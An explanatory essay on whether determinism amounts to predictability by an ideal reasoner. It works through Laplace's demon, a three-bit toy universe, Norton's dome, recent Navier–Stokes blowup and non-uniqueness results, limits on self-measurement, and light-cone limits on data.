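# Determinism and Predictability: Could an Ideal Machine Know the Future of a Deterministic Universe?

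## What is determinism, and why is it explained by an ideal predictor?

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at one moment, allow only one future. Greek atomists and Stoics already held a similar view. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) defines the strongest version of the thesis in the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's words: at any instant there is "exactly one physically possible future". The thesis is not about knowledge, and a world with nobody in it could be deterministic. Yet people very often explain determinism to newcomers by asking them to imagine a perfect reasoner who knows the laws and the complete present state of the world and works out from them everything that will ever happen.

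### Laplace's intelligence

The custom of explaining determinism through an ideal predictor owes most to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and his 1814 book about chance, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). Laplace wrote that each state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. He then imagined an intelligence that grasped, at one instant, "all the forces by which nature is animated" and the situation of everything in the universe, and that was vast enough to analyze all this mathematically. One formula would then cover the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom. Nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes".

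The intelligence Laplace describes needs the laws of nature (he speaks of forces), the complete present state of the world, and the power to calculate what follows. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. It is the best-known example of an ideal predictor, which is any reasoner with perfect data, the true laws and unlimited computing power.

The demon appears in a book about probability because Laplace took probability to measure ignorance. One of the book's examples has three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones, and asks how likely it is that a ball from the third urn will be black. Someone who knows only this says one third. Someone who learns that the first urn holds white balls says one half, and someone who learns that the first two both do is certain that the ball will be black. The probability changes with what the person knows, although the urns stay the same.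 The demon is ignorant of nothing, so for it every probability would be zero or one.

Laplace thought that astronomy gave people a faint idea of such an intelligence. Edmond Halley recognised the comet that had terrified Europe in 1456 as the one seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and forecast its closest approach to the Sun for about the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counts this as a success, though the comet actually made its closest approach in mid-March. He argues that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. But he thinks the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagines.

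Laplace's passage had little effect at first and became famous only after the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond popularised it in an 1872 lecture, according to van Strien's *Was physics ever deterministic?* (2021). Van Strien also holds that Laplace based the claim mainly on the philosophical principle that nothing happens without a cause, and less on any result in mechanics. Modern definitions mostly leave causes out. The problem with causes is that no short list of earlier events is ever quite enough to guarantee a later one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the start of a football match on television may be enough to send Ted to the fridge for a beer, but not if an asteroid is about to hit the house, or if the phone is about to ring with terrible news, and the list of exceptions is endless. The condition of everything at once might be enough,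 and the definition that physicists and philosophers of physics now use starts from there.

### States, laws and histories

A state is a complete description of a system's basic quantities at one moment. Which quantities it must include depends on the laws. Take a ball moving straight up or down under gravity. Its height after t seconds is x₀ + v₀t − ½gt², where x₀ is its starting height, v₀ its starting upward velocity, and g the acceleration due to gravity, roughly 10 metres per second squared. Suppose two balls are both 20 metres up and moving at 10 metres per second, one rising and the other falling. A second later, the first is at about 25 metres and the second at about 5. A ball's state therefore consists of its height and velocity together. Laplace's passage mentions the positions of things but not their velocities. Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit mathematician, included velocity and direction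 in his 1758 statement of determinism.

To settle the future of the universe, the snapshot must cover the whole universe. Suppose Mary looks up tonight, sees Sirius, and decides to stay outside a little longer. A perfect description of the solar system a month ago would not have settled that she would do so, because the light she saw was still outside the solar system then.

A history is a full sequence of states, one for each time. Laws sort histories into those that can happen and those that cannot. Earman (2006), in *Aspects of Determinism in Modern Physics*, writes a history as a function H which gives, for each time t, the state H(t). In these terms laws are deterministic when the following holds for any two histories H₁ and H₂ that obey them:

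If H₁(t) = H₂(t) at some time t, then H₁(t′) = H₂(t′) at every later time t′.

Under determinism, any two histories that obey the laws and agree at one time also agree at every later time. Earman's main definition is stricter and requires agreement at earlier times too. The two definitions are equivalent if the laws work equally well with time reversed, as nearly all serious candidates for fundamental laws do. *Strong Determinism* (2022) represents every possible state as a point in an enormous space and a history as a path through those points. Determinism then means that no two lawful paths ever cross.

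Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025) point out in *Deterministic Theories* that defining determinism as the past determining the future only repeats the word that needs explaining. A definition that compares histories replaces "determines" with "agree", which is clearer but still open to dispute. If two exactly similar particles swap places, philosophers disagree about whether the result is a new state, and the answer can decide whether some theories count as deterministic. Halvorson and colleagues would settle such cases by looking at the mathematics of each theory, and they treat determinism primarily as a property of theories.

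The definition specifies what would have to be true of the laws for the actual world to be deterministic, but leaves open whether it is.

### The definition by prediction

Most people first meet determinism defined by prediction rather than by uniqueness. On this definition, a universe is deterministic if a perfect reasoner who knew its laws and its state at one time could know its whole future. Hawking (1999), in the public lecture *Does God Play Dice*, moves from uniqueness to prediction in two sentences, saying that the state of the universe at one time determines its state at all other times, and that this implies we can predict the future, "in principle at least". The same step appears in recent work. *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) treats Laplace's claim that we should in theory be able to predict the future as the embodiment of causal determinism. *Mind, Matter,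 and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) separates determinism from prediction in practice but still holds that it implies prediction in principle. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, went further and defined what he called "scientific" determinism as predictability.

If the laws and the present state fix the future, then a description of the future follows from a description of the laws and the present state, as a theorem follows from axioms. A reasoner that had this description and no limits on its reasoning would therefore seem able to deduce the future. The image of such a predictor also shows what people fear in determinism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a demon who knew the world as it was a century before your birth watches your life and smiles, as one might at a marionette that knows nothing of its strings.

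Some philosophers think the ideal predictor is only a vivid way of presenting determinism. Maudlin (2025), in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*, calls Laplace's demon a rhetorical trope that Laplace and Boscovich used to express a point about well-posed mathematical problems in terms of what a mind could foresee. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, likewise says that Laplace introduced the predictor to dramatise a supposed consequence of determinism. Determinism can be stated without mentioning a predictor or anyone's knowledge. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that if the entire earlier state of the universe recurred, the present state would follow it again, a line that Weinert (2016) quotes at the head of a discussion of determinism in *Laplace's Demon*.

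It is harder to say whether the two definitions always give the same result. A small example helps show what each one requires.

### A universe of three bits

Physics teachers sometimes introduce determinism with systems that have only a few states. The opening lecture of The Theoretical Minimum (2011), a course on classical mechanics, begins with a coin and a die. A slightly richer case is a universe made of three cells in a row, each containing a 0 or a 1, in which time moves in ticks. That makes eight possible states, from 000 to 111. The only law is a rule for getting from one tick to the next:

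- the left cell takes the old value of the middle cell;
- the middle cell takes the old value of the right cell;
- the right cell becomes 1 if the old left and middle values differed, and 0 if they were the same.

In symbols, (a, b, c) becomes (b, c, a ⊕ b), where ⊕ yields 1 for unlike bits and 0 for like ones. Start the universe at 001. The left and middle cells are both 0, so the new right cell is 0, and the other two values shift along to give 01. The next state is 010. Carrying on in the same way produces this history:

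| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 001 | 010 | 101 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 001 |

At tick 7 the universe returns to its starting state, and the same seven states repeat forever. The only state missing from the table is 000, which the rule turns into 000 again, so a universe that starts there never changes.

This universe is deterministic because the rule gives each of the eight states exactly one successor. If two histories agree at some tick, they therefore agree at every later tick. That is the definition by uniqueness, and here one can check it by hand. It also holds backwards, since each state has exactly one predecessor. (If the present state is (x, y, z), the one before it was (x ⊕ z, x, y).) If the law instead let the right cell become either 0 or 1 at each tick, the universe would not be deterministic. From 001 it could go to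 010 or 011, so two histories that agreed at tick 0 could differ at tick 1, and even someone who knew everything about tick 0 could not know what would happen at tick 1.

Suppose a predictor outside the three cells, working with pencil and paper, reads the state at tick 0, which is 001, and wants to know the state at tick 1,000. She could apply the rule a thousand times. She could also notice that the history repeats every seven ticks. Since 1,000 is 142 sevens with 6 left over, the state at tick 1,000 must be the same as the state at tick 6, which is 100. Both methods give the right answer, and would for any other tick. She is Laplace's demon for this universe because she has the law, the complete present state, and enough power to calculate.

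### Outside and inside

She is also an outside predictor, meaning that she is not part of the universe she predicts and does not affect it. Laplace did not list this condition. Reading the cells does not change them, her paper is not one of them, and the universe reaches 100 at tick 1,000 whether or not she does the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Laplace may have had God in mind, and God would be an outside predictor. People and computers can only be inside predictors, which are physical parts of the universe they predict. As Hawking (2002) wrote in *Godel and the End of Physics*, "we are not angels, who view the universe from the outside"; we and our models are parts of what we are trying to describe. Ismael calls a perfect inside predictor, a subsystem that can predict every future event from knowledge of the past, a "natural oracle".

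A predictor inside the three-cell universe must be part of its cells, so let the right cell be her notepad. It can show only 0 or 1, while the universe has eight states, so she cannot write down the present state, though the point doesn't depend on the notepad's size. She also cannot choose what to write, because the rule sets the notepad's next value from the left and middle cells. And any note she makes about the future is one of the things that future depends on. The states 000 and 001 differ only in the notepad, yet the universe stays in 000 forever, while from 001 it runs through seven states.

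The same goes for any inside predictor, however large its universe. It gets its data from measurements, which are physical processes that can disturb the things measured. *The View from Within* (2026) analyzes how this affects prediction in a simplified model of physics. The predictor's calculations run on a brain or a machine that takes up space and time and obeys the same laws as everything else. Its announcements are sounds or marks that other parts of the world can react to. Its conclusions are therefore part of the history it is predicting, unlike those of an outside predictor, which are not part of any history.

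A reasoner in that position faces three obstacles. First, it needs complete data. Maudlin notes that no scientist has ever had a complete microscopic description of the universe, and that there are logical objections to any part of the universe containing one. Second, even with the data, it has to calculate the future before it happens. The third obstacle is self-reference. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light, wired to flash red when someone feeds it the prediction "green" and green when the prediction is "red". Deterministic laws allow such a box, and better data and faster calculation don't obviously help a predictor that has to tell the box what it will do next.

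## Is being determined the same as being predictable by an ideal machine?

All three obstacles apply only to predictors inside the universe. The woman with pencil and paper faced none of them, because she was outside the three cells and could work out any tick. Whether "determined" and "predictable" are equivalent therefore depends on who is predicting, and people who define determinism by prediction rarely specify the predictor.

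### How much power may the predictor have?

A predictor outside the universe with unlimited power could predict everything in a deterministic world, but saying so explains almost nothing. If it can deduce whatever follows from the laws and the present state, it can deduce the future if and only if the future follows from them, which is the idea the predictor was meant to explain. Adding the predictor places no further condition on the world.

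It is also unclear what "any power" covers. The reasoner might have to work in steps, in which case we must decide whether it may complete infinitely many of them, or it might be allowed to look at the future and ignore the laws. Each choice gives "predictable" a different meaning. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers based a 2010 argument on the difference between predictors inside the universe and predictors outside it. Rummens later conceded that the outside kind is not very well defined, because nobody can say which powers something beyond the universe may have, and thought this was probably a good reason to drop the idea.

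If the predictor is instead a machine inside the universe, the claim that it could predict everything is substantive. The laws of physics would have to permit such a machine, and it would have to overcome all three obstacles, and determinism guarantees neither. For example, the three-cell universe is deterministic, but no part of it can hold a description of the whole, so it would count as undetermined if determinism were defined as predictability by a machine inside the universe.

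The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that for people and other finite agents in the world, predictability and determinism "are simply not logically connected at all". Neither implies the other. For example, a physicist can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radioactive metal will be left next year, even if nothing determines when any particular atom will decay.

Most people who hear "ideal machine" probably picture a computer outside the universe that has exact data, unlimited memory and unlimited time, but still has to run a program to get its answers. Defining determinism as predictability by such a machine is neither empty nor obviously false, and it takes a mathematical argument to show that the definition fails.

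### The case for equating the two

Some philosophers accept the strong claim about inside predictors and say that this is what determinism ought to mean. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, takes over a definition that the philosopher Richard Boyd published in 1972. On this definition, "scientific" determinism holds for a class of systems when

- the systems behave deterministically;
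- there is a set of deterministic laws for them;
- for any event in them, there are earlier conditions that suffice for it;
- from those conditions and the laws one could, in principle, deduce the event exactly and in advance;
- one could do the same for every event whatever.

Takács adds, following Popper, that the predictor is a physical part of the system it predicts.

She gives two reasons for taking this to be determinism proper. The first is Popper's observation that Werner Heisenberg, in arguing against determinism from the limits on measuring a particle, assumed that determinism implies predictability from within, to any chosen precision. So anyone who thinks that quantum uncertainty refuted determinism is already using the predictive notion. The second is that the bare thesis is too easy to satisfy. If the universe never returns to an earlier state, the rule "same state, same sequel"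 can never fail, because there is no second occasion to compare with the first, and so the thesis puts no constraint on what happens.

The complaint that determinism is too easily satisfied works against some definitions of it, but not Earman's, which compares all the histories that the laws allow, including those that never happen. If the laws allow the right cell to become either 0 or 1, the three-cell universe is undetermined even if 001 never recurs. A stronger form of the complaint is that someone could write down a world's entire history and call the list its law. Only that history would obey the law, so every world would count as deterministic. Avoiding this requires a stricter account of what a law is, but that account need not mention predictors. For example, on the view Earman defended in 1986, laws are the best system of regularities for summarizing everything that happens, and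 a bare list is not a summary.

The reason from physics is weaker. Heisenberg may have assumed that determinism implies predictability from within the universe, but that assumption can be wrong. Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic version of quantum theory, because its laws fix a single future for each complete state. Yet its particles always have exact positions that no experimenter can fully discover. If determinism meant predictability, the theory would be indeterministic.

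Boyd's list also mixes facts about which conditions suffice for an event with facts about someone's ability to deduce the event in advance. The phrase "in principle" doesn't specify whose ability is meant. If it means that of a reasoner with no limits, the last two conditions on the list add nothing to the third. If it means that of a physical machine, they add a great deal, and a world can satisfy the first three conditions but not the others.

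### Foreknowledge in a world without laws

An undetermined world can also be predictable. In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) imagine an omniscient being who receives information from the future instead of calculating. They use this being to show that the paradox of predictability, the puzzle of a predictor that must tell a machine what the machine will do, can arise without determinism. The being is also a counterexample to defining determinism as predictability. In a world where a lamp is on or off at each tick and no law connects one tick with the next, the being could predict every flash a century ahead, even though the world is undetermined.

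Once the news arrives, the being has a record of the future, but this record makes the lamp determined only if the being is inside the world and the laws guarantee that such records are always right. In that case, the record is part of the present state, and any two lawful histories with the same record agree about the flashes it lists. If the records merely happen to be right, the laws also allow histories in which they are wrong, and the lamp remains undetermined. If the being is outside the world, its record is not part of any state of the world, so it cannot help the present fix the future.

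The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary world where everything follows deterministic laws, except that new particles appear spontaneously once every thousand years in each region a thousand light years in radius. A predictor there could be right about nearly everything for centuries, even though determinism is strictly false in that world.

### Laws that no program computes

A computer outside the universe can fail to predict its future even when the universe is deterministic and the data are perfect. Suppose a universe consists of a clock, which counts ticks, and a lamp, which shows 1 or 0. Its law is a function f that assigns 1 or 0 to every whole number, and the lamp shows f(n) at tick n. This universe is deterministic because the clock reading is part of the state, so each state has exactly one successor. For example, tick 7 is always followed by tick 8, with the lamp showing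 f(8).

Whether a computer can predict the lamp depends on whether some program computes f. A program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so all possible programs fit into one list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Strike out every program that fails to give a 1 or a 0 for some number, and call the rest P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Now let f(n) be the opposite of whatever Pₙ gives for n. With some invented entries, it looks like this:

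| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P₂ | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| P₃ | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| P₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The function f differs from P₁ on input 1, from P₂ on input 2, and from every program on the list on at least one input. Since the list contains every program that could compute f, no program computes it. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it proves that there are more functions than programs. Most functions are uncomputable. If someone chose a function by tossing a coin for each number, the probability that any program computes it would be zero.

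No single program can be right about every tick, but for any finite stretch, such as the first million ticks, some program gives all the right answers, because a programmer could write the answers into it. Prediction can fail in this way only in a universe with infinitely many possible states. The whole law of the three cells fits into a table with eight lines, so any computer can predict them by looking up the answer.

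A more serious objection is that most of these functions could not be laws. The ideal predictor is supposed to have the true laws, but most functions from numbers to 1s and 0s have no finite description that anyone could give it. If a law must be something one can write down, there are no more laws than finite texts, and the counting argument no longer applies. This only partly helps the definition, because the recipe for f (list the programs, strike out those that fail, take the opposite of the diagonal) is itself a short text, and no program computes the function it describes. No program can do the striking out, for reasons connected with Alan Turing's halting problem. Even a law of a few lines can therefore fix a future that no program can work out.

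### Norton's dome

In the deterministic worlds above, prediction failed because the predictor was limited in some way. A being that somehow had the whole table of f would know the lamp's future. In a different kind of case, even complete knowledge is not enough. The best-known example in classical physics is a dome devised by the philosopher of physics John Norton.

A point-sized ball rests on top of a perfectly rigid, frictionless dome. Let r be its distance from the top, measured along the surface. Norton chose the shape so that at distance r the surface lies (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top, where g is again the acceleration due to gravity. The ball's acceleration down the slope is g times the steepness of the surface, and for this shape it comes to the square root of r, in suitable units. Newton's second law then gives

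r″ = √r,

where r″ is the acceleration. The ball starts at the top, at rest, so r = 0 and its speed is 0.

One solution is that r stays 0 for ever. At the top the force is zero, so the acceleration is zero and the ball stays where it is. But there are others. Pick any time T, let the ball rest until T, and afterwards let

r = (t − T)⁴/144.

To check this, differentiate twice. The speed is (t − T)³/36 and the acceleration is (t − T)²/12. The square root of (t − T)⁴/144 is also (t − T)²/12, so the equation holds at every moment. At T itself the distance, speed and acceleration are all zero, so the motion joins smoothly to the rest before it. Here are three of the histories that Newton's law allows:

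| Time | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r if T = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 9 |
| r if T = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| r if the ball never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three histories share the same state at time 0 but all differ by time 7, which violates Earman's condition. An ideal predictor with the law, the exact state and unlimited computing power could list every possible future of the ball but could not tell which one will happen. Newton's law gives no probabilities for the different values of T and does not determine which way the ball will roll.

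Near the top of an ordinary rounded hill, the equation of motion is roughly r″ = r. A ball that starts at rest exactly at the top has only one possible future, which is to stay there. A ball that starts at rest a billionth of a unit away takes about 21 seconds to move one unit. Someone who cannot measure a billionth of a unit will be surprised when the ball rolls off, but a better measurement would have let them predict it. On Norton's dome, even a perfect measurement of the ball's starting state would not settle whether or when it will move.

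The dome differs from the ordinary hill in how quickly the force grows near the top. On the hill, the force always equals the distance from the top. On the dome, the force is 0.1 at a distance of 0.01, or ten times the distance, and 0.01 at a distance of 0.0001, or a hundred times the distance. This ratio grows without limit as the distance shrinks. The standard theorem that an equation of motion has only one solution assumes the Lipschitz condition, which requires the ratio to stay below some fixed number.

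Running the motion backwards makes the odd solutions easier to understand. A ball moving up the dome at speed 6 when r = 9 reaches the top after 6 seconds with no speed left. On the ordinary hill, a ball with just enough speed to reach the top keeps getting closer but never arrives. Newton's laws work equally well with time reversed, so if a ball can come to rest at the top of the dome at a definite moment, a ball at rest there can also start moving at a definite moment.

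The ball obeys Newton's first law if that law requires only that a body have zero acceleration when no force acts on it. T is the last instant of rest, when the force and the acceleration are both zero, and there is no first instant of motion. At every later instant the ball is already off the top, and its acceleration matches the force on it exactly. Objectors often ask what sets the ball going at T, since no push occurs and the first law seems to require a body at rest to stay at rest until a force acts on it. But reading the law as a ban on starting to move without a prior push makes it an extra law that does not follow from the second.

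Another objection is that nobody can build the dome out of atoms, because its surface has infinite curvature at the top. Rounding off the tip, however slightly, makes the force satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so the ball has only one possible future. A real dome would also bend a little under the ball's weight. These points are right, so the dome is no evidence that any actual ball is undetermined. But it is still a counterexample to the claim that Newton's second law alone guarantees one future for every arrangement of forces.

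One could therefore restrict Newtonian mechanics to forces that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. This excludes the dome, but it also makes the claim that Newtonian mechanics is deterministic uninteresting, at least for systems like this one, because the condition was chosen to make the claim true. A better defence would give an independent physical reason for excluding infinitely sharp curvature. Without one, "Newtonian mechanics" could mean any of several theories, some of which allow the dome, and whether it is deterministic depends on which one is meant.

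### Fluids: solutions that stop and solutions that branch

The dome is an invention, but the Navier–Stokes equations are the standard description of flowing water and air. They read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν the viscosity, which smooths out differences in speed, and f any outside force. The second equation keeps the fluid from being compressed. The state of the fluid is its velocity everywhere at one moment. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: smooth flows stay smooth for ever; they break down, but the evolution remains unique in an appropriate sense; or they break down and several continuations exist. The famous million-dollar problem about these equations separates the first possibility from the other two. The mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya put the emphasis on uniqueness,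 and that is the issue that matters for determinism.

A solution can break down without branching. A much simpler equation has the same behaviour: a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. The only solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99, and undefined at time 1. A predictor can calculate y at every earlier time and the exact time at which the solution ends. Any two solutions that agree at one time agree for as long as both exist, so the condition on pairs of histories holds. Yet the starting value does not determine what happens at time 2, because the solution does not extend past time 1.

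In September 2026 OpenAI published the first proof that Navier–Stokes flows can stop in this way, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes the flow. The fluid starts at rest, the force acts only within a bounded region, and the total kinetic energy stays bounded, yet at time 1 the speed becomes infinite at a single point. As the time t approaches 1, the top speed is at least a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. This lower bound grows slightly more than tenfold each time the remaining time shrinks a hundredfold.

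Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on 20 November that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force on the fluid. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also proved this for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. For Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster first built an approximate solution numerically, one that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

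None of these breakdowns gives a smooth flow two futures. Dahne and Šverák (2026) explain in *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* that solutions in any reasonable class are unique for as long as they stay smooth, so the starting state determines the flow until it breaks down. What happens afterwards depends on what one accepts as a continuation. In 1934 Jean Leray introduced weak solutions, which satisfy the equations only in an averaged sense and so can pass through points where the velocity is infinite. The useful ones also obey a rule that the kinetic energy at any time plus the energy lost to friction so far may not exceed the starting energy. These are now called Leray–Hopf solutions, and they exist for all time and agree with the smooth solution until it breaks down.

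Hou, Wang and Yang (2025) proved in *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* that infinitely many Leray–Hopf solutions can start from the same flow, with no outside force. The starting flow is smooth everywhere except at one point, and near that point its speed grows like one over the distance. They looked for a flow whose pattern keeps its shape as it spreads, so that it is stationary in coordinates that spread with it. In those coordinates, time is measured by its logarithm, which goes to minus infinity as time goes back to zero. A small disturbance that grows steadily in logarithmic time therefore shrinks to nothing as it is traced back to the start. A computer-assisted proof established that such a pattern and such a disturbance exist. The flows with and without the disturbance begin in the same state and differ at every later time,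 much as the balls with T = 1 and T = 5 begin in the same state on the dome.

Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a second proof, which needs no computer, in *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray-Hopf Solutions*. They start with an infinite series of swirls nested around one point, each smaller than the last by a fixed ratio. They cut the series off at some small swirl and add a slight disturbance there, which grows as it passes outward from swirl to swirl until it reaches a fixed, visible size. The time each stage takes is proportional to the square of the swirl's radius, so if each swirl were a tenth as wide as the next, each stage would take a hundredth as long as the next, and infinitely many stages would fit into a finite time. Including ever smaller swirls shrinks the initial disturbance towards zero without shrinking its later effect, so in the limit flows that start out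 identical can later differ.

This goes beyond ordinary sensitivity to small errors. On the rounded hill, halving the initial error lets the predictor forecast a little further ahead, and removing the error gives a perfect forecast. In the nested swirls, the extra time gained from each improvement shrinks so fast that the total stays finite, and a perfect forecast is impossible even with no initial error.

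The amount of branching depends on which solutions count as lawful. Hou, Qin and their co-authors note that Alexey Cheskidov, Mimi Dai and Stan Palasek had found branching even from a smooth start, in a class of solutions that lets energy enter the flow from arbitrarily small scales. The energy rule excludes those solutions while the smooth flow lasts. This choice resembles the one over the dome, but here there is an obvious physical reason for the extra condition, because friction should not create energy.

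Nobody has yet proved that a single Navier–Stokes flow can start smooth, break down and then branch. The proofs of breakdown start with a smooth flow, but the proofs of branching under the energy rule start with one that is already infinite at a point. Dahne and Šverák proved that the full sequence can occur in a related equation, the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, which physicists use in optics and superconductivity. For some values of its parameters, two solutions agree from a smooth start until breakdown and differ afterwards. Their example has infinite total energy because the starting state fades too slowly at large distances, but they expect that a later construction can avoid this.

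Dahne and Šverák doubt that any principle could pick out the right continuation in their case. They think the equation is incomplete, and that finding out what happens next requires looking at the underlying physics it approximates. For Navier–Stokes, they allow that branching may happen only in unstable cases that a typical flow would never meet. Either way, water consists of molecules, and the equations stop describing it well before any speed becomes infinite. A branching solution would show that the fluid's velocity at every point is not enough to fix its future, but it would leave open whether the positions and motions of the molecules are enough.

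## Could a predictor inside the universe get the data it needs?

Even if a predictor inside the universe could calculate anything instantly, it would need somewhere to store its data, signals from distant events that arrived in time, and measurements precise enough that small errors did not ruin the forecast.

### Storage

In a universe of five bits, a machine that occupies two of them has 2² = 4 possible states, while the universe has 2⁵ = 32. If the machine reads 01, the other three bits could be anything from 000 to 111, so the universe could be in any of eight states, and nothing in the machine distinguishes them. In general, if a machine has n of the universe's N bits, each of its readings is compatible with 2^(N−n) states of the universe. Even if the machine filled all but ten bits, each reading would still be compatible with 1,024 states.

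A cleverer code does not help. If the reading 01 stands for the state 01110, it will be false in the seven other states in which the machine also reads 01. Waiting does not help either if the law works backwards as well as forwards, as the law of the three cells does. A complete record of yesterday's state would be compatible with only one state today, but every reading of the machine is compatible with eight.

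This proof works by counting, so it needs a finite number of states. In classical physics a position can have infinitely many decimal places, so a part can store as much information as the whole. One perfectly precise dial could store the two positions 0.471… and 0.925… by alternating their digits, as 0.497215….

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, which covers such cases too. Suppose two states of the whole system, A and B, differ only outside the observer. The observer's own condition r, including every memory and instrument, is then the same in both. An observer who takes r to mean A is wrong whenever the system is in B, and vice versa. An observer who is never wrong must therefore take r to mean "A or B", and so cannot tell them apart. The dial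 fails for this reason. Its digits might happen to match the rest of the world, but the same digits could occur with the rest of the world arranged differently.

The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, and for deterministic and probabilistic laws. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom, or independent quantities, than the whole system. Two quantum systems are entangled when measurements on them are more closely correlated than separate descriptions of the two could explain. Breuer also concluded that an observer entangled with something outside itself cannot measure the correlations between the two.

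Breuer's result concerns complete knowledge of the whole universe, which most forecasts do not need. For example, a notebook too small to record the state of the universe can still hold the date of the next eclipse.

### Worlds with a short description

The argument about A and B assumes that both are possible. If the laws ruled out B, the observer could correctly infer A from r. A part of the universe could then hold a true description of the whole, provided the description was short enough to fit.

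Eddy Chen's *Strong Determinism* describes worlds in which a predictor would need no data. A theory is strongly deterministic if its fundamental laws allow exactly one history, so a reasoner could deduce everything from the laws alone. To help a predictor, the laws also have to be simple. For example, adding the exact starting state to Newton's laws would leave only one possible history, but for N particles that state consists of 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum, and a predictor would save no space by storing them as a law.

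Chen illustrates a simple one with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern that a one-line rule generates. Each point on a flat surface stands for a number c, usually a complex one. The rule starts at 0 and repeatedly squares the result and adds c. If the results stay within bounds, the point belongs to the set. For c = −1 the results alternate between 0 and −1, so −1 is in the set. For c = 1 they run 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 is not. In the Mandelbrot world, this rule is the law of nature and determines where in space and time there is matter. It therefore fixes the whole history of that world, although working that history out may be beyond any computer.

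A predictor who knew the whole history of her universe might still be unable to predict what comes next, because she might not know which point in that history she had reached. Suppose a law of the three-cell universe says that it starts at 001. Only one history is then possible, the cycle of seven states. The predictor's notepad, the right cell, is 1 at ticks 0, 2, 3 and 4, and 0 at ticks 1, 5 and 6. Even if she somehow knew the entire history, she could not tell from a 1 which of the four ticks it was, or what came next.

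Chen's realistic example has a similar gap. It builds on the many-worlds version of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of an experiment occurs in some branch of reality. Chen adds a simple law that picks out one starting state for all of reality, so a demon could deduce the history of all the branches together. But a person inside would not know which branch they were in, and would still have to use probabilities to forecast the next experiment. It may also be impossible to find out whether the actual world is strongly deterministic, since Chen thinks this theory may agree with its rivals on everything anyone can observe.

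### Reach

According to special relativity, no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 1.08 billion kilometres (one light-hour) in an hour. Suppose that at noon on Monday a predictor on Earth wants to know exactly what a light detector beside her will record by noon on Tuesday. At 6 a.m. on Monday, a spacecraft 10 light-hours away sent a flash towards Earth, which will arrive at 4 p.m. and set off the detector. At noon, the latest signal she can have received from the spacecraft left it at 2 a.m., four hours before the flash.

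| Distance from Earth | Latest event she can know about at noon on Monday | Latest event that can affect the detector by noon on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 11 a.m. Monday | 11 a.m. Tuesday |
| 10 light-hours | 2 a.m. Monday | 2 a.m. Tuesday |
| 24 light-hours | noon Sunday | noon Monday |
| 10 light-days | noon Friday, 10 days before | noon Saturday, 9 days before |

At every distance, she is missing a full day of events, and older data does not fix this. By Monday noon, she can have learned what everything within 10 light-days was like ten days earlier, but Tuesday's recording depends on what everything within 11 light-days was like at that time. Her data therefore covers about 75% of the volume she needs. Going back a year raises this to about 99%, but however far back she goes, she is missing a shell one light-day thick.

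An event's past light cone is the set of events from which a signal could have reached it. Popper used light cones to argue against "scientific" determinism in *The Open Universe* (1982). Special relativity appears deterministic because complete data on a slice through an event's past light cone fix the event. But nobody can collect all those data before the event occurs, so nobody can use them to predict it.

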